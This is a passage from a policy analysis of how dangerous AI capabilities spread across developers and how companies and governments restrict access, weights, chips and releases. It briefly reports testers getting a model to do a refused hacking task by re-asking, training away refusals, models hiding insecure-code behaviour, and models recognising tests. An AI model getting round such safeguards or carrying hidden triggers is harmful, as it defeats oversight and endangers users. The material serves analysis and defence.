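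Cottier had also expected something like this, giving a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread its results. He suggested Meta as a candidate. Four years later, the forecast still holds, mostly because of Chinese companies.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper on structured access describes how developers can give people "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a model instead of handing it over. The developer keeps the weights and decides what each user may do. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 was an early example.

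Anthropic (2026) lists four layers of protection that it planned in 2024 for more dangerous models. First, Anthropic checks who the customer is and what the work is for, and may relax some safeguards for a trusted customer. Second, classifiers screen prompts and answers in real time and can block them. Third, in slower monitoring, a cheap model might scan all the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Fourth, staff look for new ways around the safeguards and close them.

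None of this works on a model that people have downloaded, and they can often train away its refusals as well. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without any retraining, by asking again a few times.

Under structured access, a developer may let outsiders only send text to a model, or also fine-tune it or study its internal activity. More access helps both safety researchers and people trying to steal the model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that nobody understands the consequences of these options well enough to choose between them responsibly. Cottier suggests extending structured access to datasets by letting outsiders train models on data they cannot copy.

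### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the largest test so far of giving a dangerous model to defenders first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use.

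The partners used the time to search their own code. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

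Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. "Serious" below means high or critical severity.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Mythos Preview, any severity | 23,019 |
| Serious, in the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
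| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Serious flaws known to be patched | 75 |

Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to confirm each one, report it and write a fix. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. The last figure is low partly because projects normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

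The situation had improved only a little by about September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which about 2,500 had reached the projects. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the counts come from Anthropic's records.

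### Was five months enough?

Five months was probably enough for large companies to do a lot of good, because they own their code, employ people to repair it and can send updates to their customers. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had much less chance. Even the higher figure of 421 patches is only about 20 a week. In May Anthropic expected its first search to yield nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws, which would take almost four years to repair at that rate. Maintainers who rated the flaws themselves called only 51% of them serious, compared with 92% in Claude's ratings, so the true backlog may be smaller, but it would still be far too large to clear in five months.

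Publishing a repair also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases before the updates reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Defenders therefore have to distribute repairs quickly as well as write them.

Some people thought the restriction had failed much earlier. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could now confine these abilities to well-meaning users. But that summer's open-weight models were still weaker than the best closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 flaws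 in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed it on about 20. The restriction therefore still had some value in July, although Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the whole exercise "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also complains that outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account, and the discrepancies Garrity found support this complaint. Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of many unpatched flaws. Once it reveals a flaw, anyone can check the details against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious.

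Independent tests provide stronger evidence of Mythos Preview's skill at attacking than of its skill at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of building attacks, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend. That is stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2, a precedent that *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* mentions.

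### When a rival does not wait

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, caught up far sooner than Zhipu did. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at hacking, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. A later version of Mythos Preview then regained the lead, completing AISI's simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5 (AISI).

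OpenAI did not need to learn anything from Anthropic to match Claude Mythos in these tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. If so, a developer can't keep others from gaining this ability by hiding how its own model acquired it, because every company is trying to improve those general skills.

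OpenAI kept its safeguards when it moved to general sale, and it and Anthropic have since moved towards similar arrangements. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. The public version declines risky requests about hacking and biology or passes them to another Claude model, while approved defenders and researchers get fewer refusals. SC Magazine UK reports that OpenAI likewise reserves the strongest defensive abilities of GPT-5.6 for approved users. In October Anthropic replaced its original scheme with three levels of access. Tiered access lets a company sell its best model widely without giving everyone the same abilities, but it depends on the classifiers and on checking who the users are.

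### Promises that depend on competitors

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Competition makes these promises harder to keep, and two leading companies account for this in their policies.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective". OpenAI has since described the framework containing this clause as the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

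Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic does promise to follow them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, and it remains free to pause.

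The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, others will keep developing the technology. Anthropic argued that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, adds that the old policy had always allowed for revision if others did not make similar commitments, but concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

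Critics took the old promise more seriously. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such promises from AI companies at all. It also raises the question of why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

Anthropic is probably right that one developer pausing alone would achieve little while several rivals are weeks behind. But the argument for relaxing safeguards applies only to dangers that a rival's model already poses. In July the best closed models completed AISI's network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while the open-weight Kimi K3 completed it in one. Safeguards on the closed models therefore still denied attackers a capability they could not get from a model they could download. By the time an open-weight model catches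 up, the leaders usually have a better model, and its safeguards matter for the same reason.

Open-weight releases also make it hard to reverse a decision to relax safeguards under such a clause. If a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival is selling a dangerous model, it can restore them when the rival improves its own. But a rival that has published its model's weights cannot take them back, so the company has a permanent excuse for relaxing its safeguards at that level of ability. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. A conditional promise could restrain several companies at once, since each would have a reason to keep its safeguards as long as the others did. Someone outside the companies would have to check that they were doing so. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

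### Guarding the weights and the methods

A developer that withholds its weights also has to prevent their theft. Anthropic's planned controls include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights as a trap for intruders. In May 2025 the company narrowed the security standard for its most capable models at the time, which no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

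Because model weights are large files, a company that limits how fast data can leave its servers has longer to notice a theft. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second.

Anthropic recommends a higher security standard for models that could greatly speed up AI research, roughly level 4 of the five defined by RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers. In a stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold at which this recommendation applies, based on what it expected from future models. But level 4 is a recommendation for the industry, and at that threshold Anthropic itself promises ambitious research into security and detailed logs of AI development, without guaranteeing that the weights will be safe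 from such attackers.

Methods are harder to guard than weights, because an engineer can remember an idea and take it to the next job. Most known thefts from leading developers have involved this kind of information. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' internal discussions of their technology but had not reached the systems that held the models. Anthropic planned to restrict training techniques and settings to staff who need them. Such restrictions offer some protection but make it harder for researchers to learn from one another.

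### Channels between companies

Developers can share safety information with rivals while giving away little that would help them train a better model. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities in their models. That August OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models.

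Cottier wanted leading developers to discuss privately which algorithmic insights they should not publish. He estimated a 20% chance (90% interval 1–50%) that such talks would prevent the publication of one insight a year as important as the Chinchilla scaling law. That law turned out to save less compute than he had assumed, so the talks would have gained less time than he thought. Leading companies have since become secretive for commercial reasons anyway, and an agreement between competitors to withhold research might break competition law.

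### What secrecy costs

The developers of the first open models of GPT-3's size thought secrecy was itself a safety problem. Meta's researchers wrote in their paper on OPT-175B that restricted access had held back work on bias, toxic language and reliability. AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to model weights.

An interface can meet part of that need. Cottier thought that researchers could use OpenAI's interface to learn a good deal about how such models behave, because the models of that time were not radically different from one another. Even so, he guessed that access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would at least double the amount of relevant research. He estimated that this access would speed up progress on practical tasks by only about two weeks (90% interval 0–2 months) and would hardly affect the leading developers' next models. If these estimates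 are right, publishing the weights of a model that the leaders have already surpassed is worthwhile, provided that the model cannot do serious harm.

That condition was easy to meet in 2022 and is much harder to meet now. For more dangerous models, a developer can bring researchers in under contract, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But the researchers then need permission from the company they are studying, which may refuse its critics. Independent review only partly solves this problem. At Anthropic, METR saw the evidence but could not publish most of it.

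Restricted access also gives more power to already powerful companies. The first partners to use Mythos Preview included several of the world's largest technology firms, which could repair their products months before smaller competitors could search theirs for flaws. Anthropic argues that protecting these firms' software first protects the most people, because billions rely on it. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its argument is reasonable for a period of months, but it does not justify letting one company decide who gets protected first. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

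## What governments can regulate when many organisations hold similar models

A developer can restrict only its own model, but a government can regulate every developer in its jurisdiction, the companies that sell them chips, and the people who use the models. Some of these rules still work after an ability has spread to dozens of organisations. Others are designed for a handful of large developers and don't cover anyone who starts from a downloaded model.

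### Chips and computing

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips suit this kind of control because few companies can make them and a large training run needs thousands. The House Select Committee on China argued in 2026 that China still could not make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality it wanted. In the committee's view, this left China with weaker chips and lagging models, and dependent on foreign cloud services.

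US export controls on advanced chips do seem to slow Chinese developers, but nobody can observe how far behind they would be without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay just within the original rules, and could sell it in China until the US government tightened them in October 2023.

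Chinese companies also get access to restricted chips. MLex's *US House committee warns China maintains pathways to procure AI chips* (2026) describes smuggling networks, purchases through shell companies and remote use of chips in other countries. The Washington think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China repeated reports that the company used tens of thousands of restricted chips. DeepSeek's own figure of 2,048 chips covers a single training run, so both numbers could be right.

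American policy has also been mixed. The government approved exports of Nvidia's second most advanced chip in December 2025, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. *US House committee urges stricter controls to win AI chip race* (Whitford, 2026) describes several bills that would further restrict access to chips, computing and chipmaking tools.

How much chip smuggling matters depends on what the buyer wants to train. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to finish training in 100 days if each chip performed about 330 trillion operations a second, as DeepSeek's did when training V3.

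| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 110 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| A run at the threshold in US state laws | 10²⁶ | 35,000 |
| A run ten times larger | 10²⁷ | 350,000 |

Fourteen eight-chip servers are enough to train another GPT-3, and no customs service could reliably stop a shipment that small. The largest training run in the table would require two and a half times as many chips as CNAS's middle estimate of the number smuggled in a year, and one company would have to hold them all.

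Each ability moves up this table as the compute it needs falls. If that compute falls tenfold a year, a job that needs 350,000 chips today will need 35,000 after one year and 3,500 after two. Export controls can therefore keep a new ability out of reach for a while, but they soon stop mattering as the ability gets older.

Published weights weaken the controls in a different way, because a company that downloads a model doesn't need chips to train it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), in a passage quoted by longform.social, argues that open models reduce the computing needed to use AI, so China's industry depends less and less on the newest hardware. This argument is convincing for a factory that fine-tunes Qwen, but less so for Alibaba, which has to train the next version of the model.

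### What the law asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to attack it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as versions of one template, which began with California's SB 53. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble the California law, and Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026.

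| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
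| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Californian law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

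The law mainly requires disclosure. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so it triggers the report, but the law doesn't forbid it. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights, but a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company might have no critical safety incident to report.

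Illinois went furthest in checking compliance. According to Wilson Sonsini, from January 2028 an outside auditor must examine each year whether a large developer is meeting the law's requirements for its framework, and may see the unredacted documents. California's bill once included audits too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's supporters dropped the audits in response to opponents, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

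### Too many models and too few

Lawmakers use compute because developers know how much they will use before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check the amount. Testing a model's capabilities would measure the danger more directly, but developers can do that only once the model exists. Testing has also become less reliable, as more models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time. As budgets rise, more models exceed it each year, including some that are far behind the leaders, while better methods let other developers reach the same abilities with compute below the threshold. The table shows how much compute later developers would need to match a dangerous ability that first appeared in a hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

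| Years later | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ |

At the slower rate, the American laws stop covering new models with this ability in the second year, while the EU's presumption still applies after three. At the faster rate, the American laws stop covering them within a year and the EU's presumption stops applying within two. The problem has already arisen with DeepSeek V3, which took about a third of the EU's compute threshold to train and which DeepSeek turned into R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025.

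The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance because many businesses use it, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The bill originally gave the attorney general some power to adjust the rules by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

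California's legislators anticipated this gap. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but wrote into the law that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, in which case "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, in 2025, partly addressed the gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A regulator would still have to prove where the training data came from, which Anthropic and OpenAI have found hard even with their own traffic records.

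Regulation is also harder when two companies train a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. California counts both amounts, so the result is a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used enough compute to cross the threshold, and on the most natural reading of the law, neither company has.

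### Restricting published weights

The American government came close to regulating weights directly in January 2025, when it issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise limits on release as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for imposing them.

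The debate in Congress has been mostly about Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on their use by American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Their 12 recommendations, as summarised by Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, include:

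- an American programme to build open-weight models
- an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* also reports that the administration was considering the milder step of making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Other bills would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)), or could lead to sanctions on companies that distil American models without permission (Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). Existing sanctions do little to limit the use of Chinese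 models. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts what Americans may export to a company, so anyone can still download Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. The chairs are right that models are harder to trace, since a developer can rename an altered model and build it into another product, while a radio stays on its mast. But weights on an American server do not send data to China by themselves, and they keep working if Alibaba stops publishing new models. The more realistic worry is that companies will depend on the next version. The chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company affected by either could keep using its old version or spend some months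 switching to another model.

Hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a developer could train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances that ordinary tests might never produce. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger making the more general point that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The chairs also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in American companies would not have helped those banks, because it would not have applied to the attacker. Such a ban could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but governments would need a different measure to address misuse by people who have already downloaded the weights.

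### The case for openness, and rules for releasing

If governments restricted the publication of model weights, society would lose some real benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets these out. Published weights help safety research and let outsiders check a developer's claims. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. Defenders can run security tools without asking a foreign supplier's permission. Openness also limits the power of a few companies. These benefits are real even though several of the paper's authors work for Zhipu, which gains from the argument. The others belong to Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation.

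Under the same framework, some models should stay closed. Developers would judge a model by the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from it, since others can remove the safeguards, and would accept less danger than they would from a closed model. The framework then sorts releases into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (release in stages or only to approved users) and a red zone (hold back). Özcan and colleagues propose a similar approach, with more openness for models that developers can show to be safe.

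Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from the pretraining text the most promising safeguard that still works after a model is published. A model that never learned the material is much harder to retrain for misuse than one that learned it and was trained to refuse. This probably works better for biology than for hacking, because models learn hacking skills along with ordinary programming. Someone can also supply the missing information in a prompt.

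Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then sold access, and published the weights last. Staging gives defenders some warning, but anyone can still get the model once the weights are published.

The baseline is a harder problem, because many proposals are based on how much danger a release adds to what people can already get. This test is sensible when there is only one developer, but when there are a dozen, each can publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully say that it added little. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such small steps can add up. California's law excludes dangers from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

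### A start-up with a downloaded model

A start-up in San Francisco could download the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations and sell the resulting assistant in America and Europe. Airbnb does something similar on a much larger scale. Its assistant, built on customised Qwen models running on servers in the United States, handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The House committees did not accuse Airbnb of breaking any law.

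Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training compute was about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under both thresholds.

| Rules | Alibaba | The start-up |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No duties for this model | No duties |
| EU AI Act | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, by August 2027 | Must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine |
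| US export controls | Limits on the chips it can buy | No limit on using the model |
| The House chairs' proposals | Possible penalties if it distilled American models | Could not use the model in federal contract work |

Alibaba is exempt from the EU's fuller documentation duties because Qwen3 has an open licence and falls below the systemic-risk threshold. The start-up would take on a model developer's duties in Europe only if it changed the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a substantial change at a third of the original training compute, which for this model is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The start-up's fine-tuning takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

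If Alibaba publishes a successor trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it becomes a large frontier developer under California law, because its revenue is far above $500 million and the definition is not limited to American companies. The San Francisco company would still have no obligations under that law. California could probably collect a fine from Alibaba, which has data centres in the United States, more easily than from a Chinese start-up with no assets there.

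These laws therefore require nobody to do several useful tasks. The start-up does not have to check whether fine-tuning damaged the safeguards, look for hidden behaviour or install a corrected version when Alibaba finds a fault. If the assistant helps someone carry out an attack, California lets any member of the public report it but does not require the start-up to do anything. Ordinary law on privacy, contracts and consumer protection still applies, and a customer might sue. But Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, and Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

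### Users and the companies that rent them computers

Hacking and fraud are crimes whichever model the criminal uses, but people who run a model privately are hard to catch because its developer can't see what they do with it. Cloud companies may see more, because the largest open-weight models need more than one server and most people who want to run one have to rent. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their large customers are, watch for suspicious activity and be ready to shut down a harmful model quickly.

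This control weakens in the same way as export controls. As smaller models acquire an ability, users who want it can switch from a rented cluster to a desktop computer. An attacker can also rent from a provider in a country without such rules. A criminal doesn't need the skill to remove safeguards, since one capable group can do it and publish the altered copy. Websites that host models could take such copies down, which would at least make them harder for casual users to find.

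### Using the lag to prepare

If an ability is going to spread anyway, governments can use the months before it does to prepare. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period for building defences, between when a leading developer discovers a dangerous ability and when irresponsible actors get it. They want governments to make leading developers share what they find.

Current laws are slow to warn defenders. If a company discovers a new hacking skill in its own tests, releases the model two months later, and an open-weight equivalent follows five months after that, defenders could have seven months to prepare. But California's government may learn about the risks of internal use only from a quarterly summary, which could take up to three months to arrive, and it must limit access to people with a specific need to know. The hospitals and banks that have to update their software could still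 learn of the danger only on the day the company releases the model.

The best defences work regardless of which model an attacker has. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who is buying, which stops an attacker whether the recipe came from GPT-6, GLM or a textbook. Patching software also helps whichever model the attacker uses, as does monitoring by banks for unusual transfers and by network operators for intruders. When planning such defences, what downloadable models can do matters more than how many months they lag behind, and CNAS (2026) recommends judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities.

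Preparing defences is not always enough. Before GLM-5.3 arrived, maintainers could not patch most of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology the attacker may keep the advantage even against a defender with a better model, and that some defences, such as scanning private messages for manipulation, would invade people's privacy. Where defence seems unlikely to work, they think governments may have to restrict development itself, and should prepare the means to do so before they need them. Restrictions would be easiest while only a few companies have the ability, but there is also the least evidence of danger at that stage.

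### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Neither American state laws nor Chinese rules have much force over laboratories in the other country, so any limit on the most dangerous releases would need the support of both governments. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios.

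Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. If both sides confirm the agreement Bessent described, it would considerably extend the one Xi and President Biden reached in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

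None of these announced points restricts chip exports or the publication of weights. The incident channel could still help with open-weight models. If someone used GLM-5.3 against an American hospital, Zhipu's engineers would know more than anyone about how the model behaves and how to detect its use. The channel would be more useful if it also carried warnings before a release, such as a list of the flaws that Zhipu's vetted partners had exploited, while there was still time to patch them.
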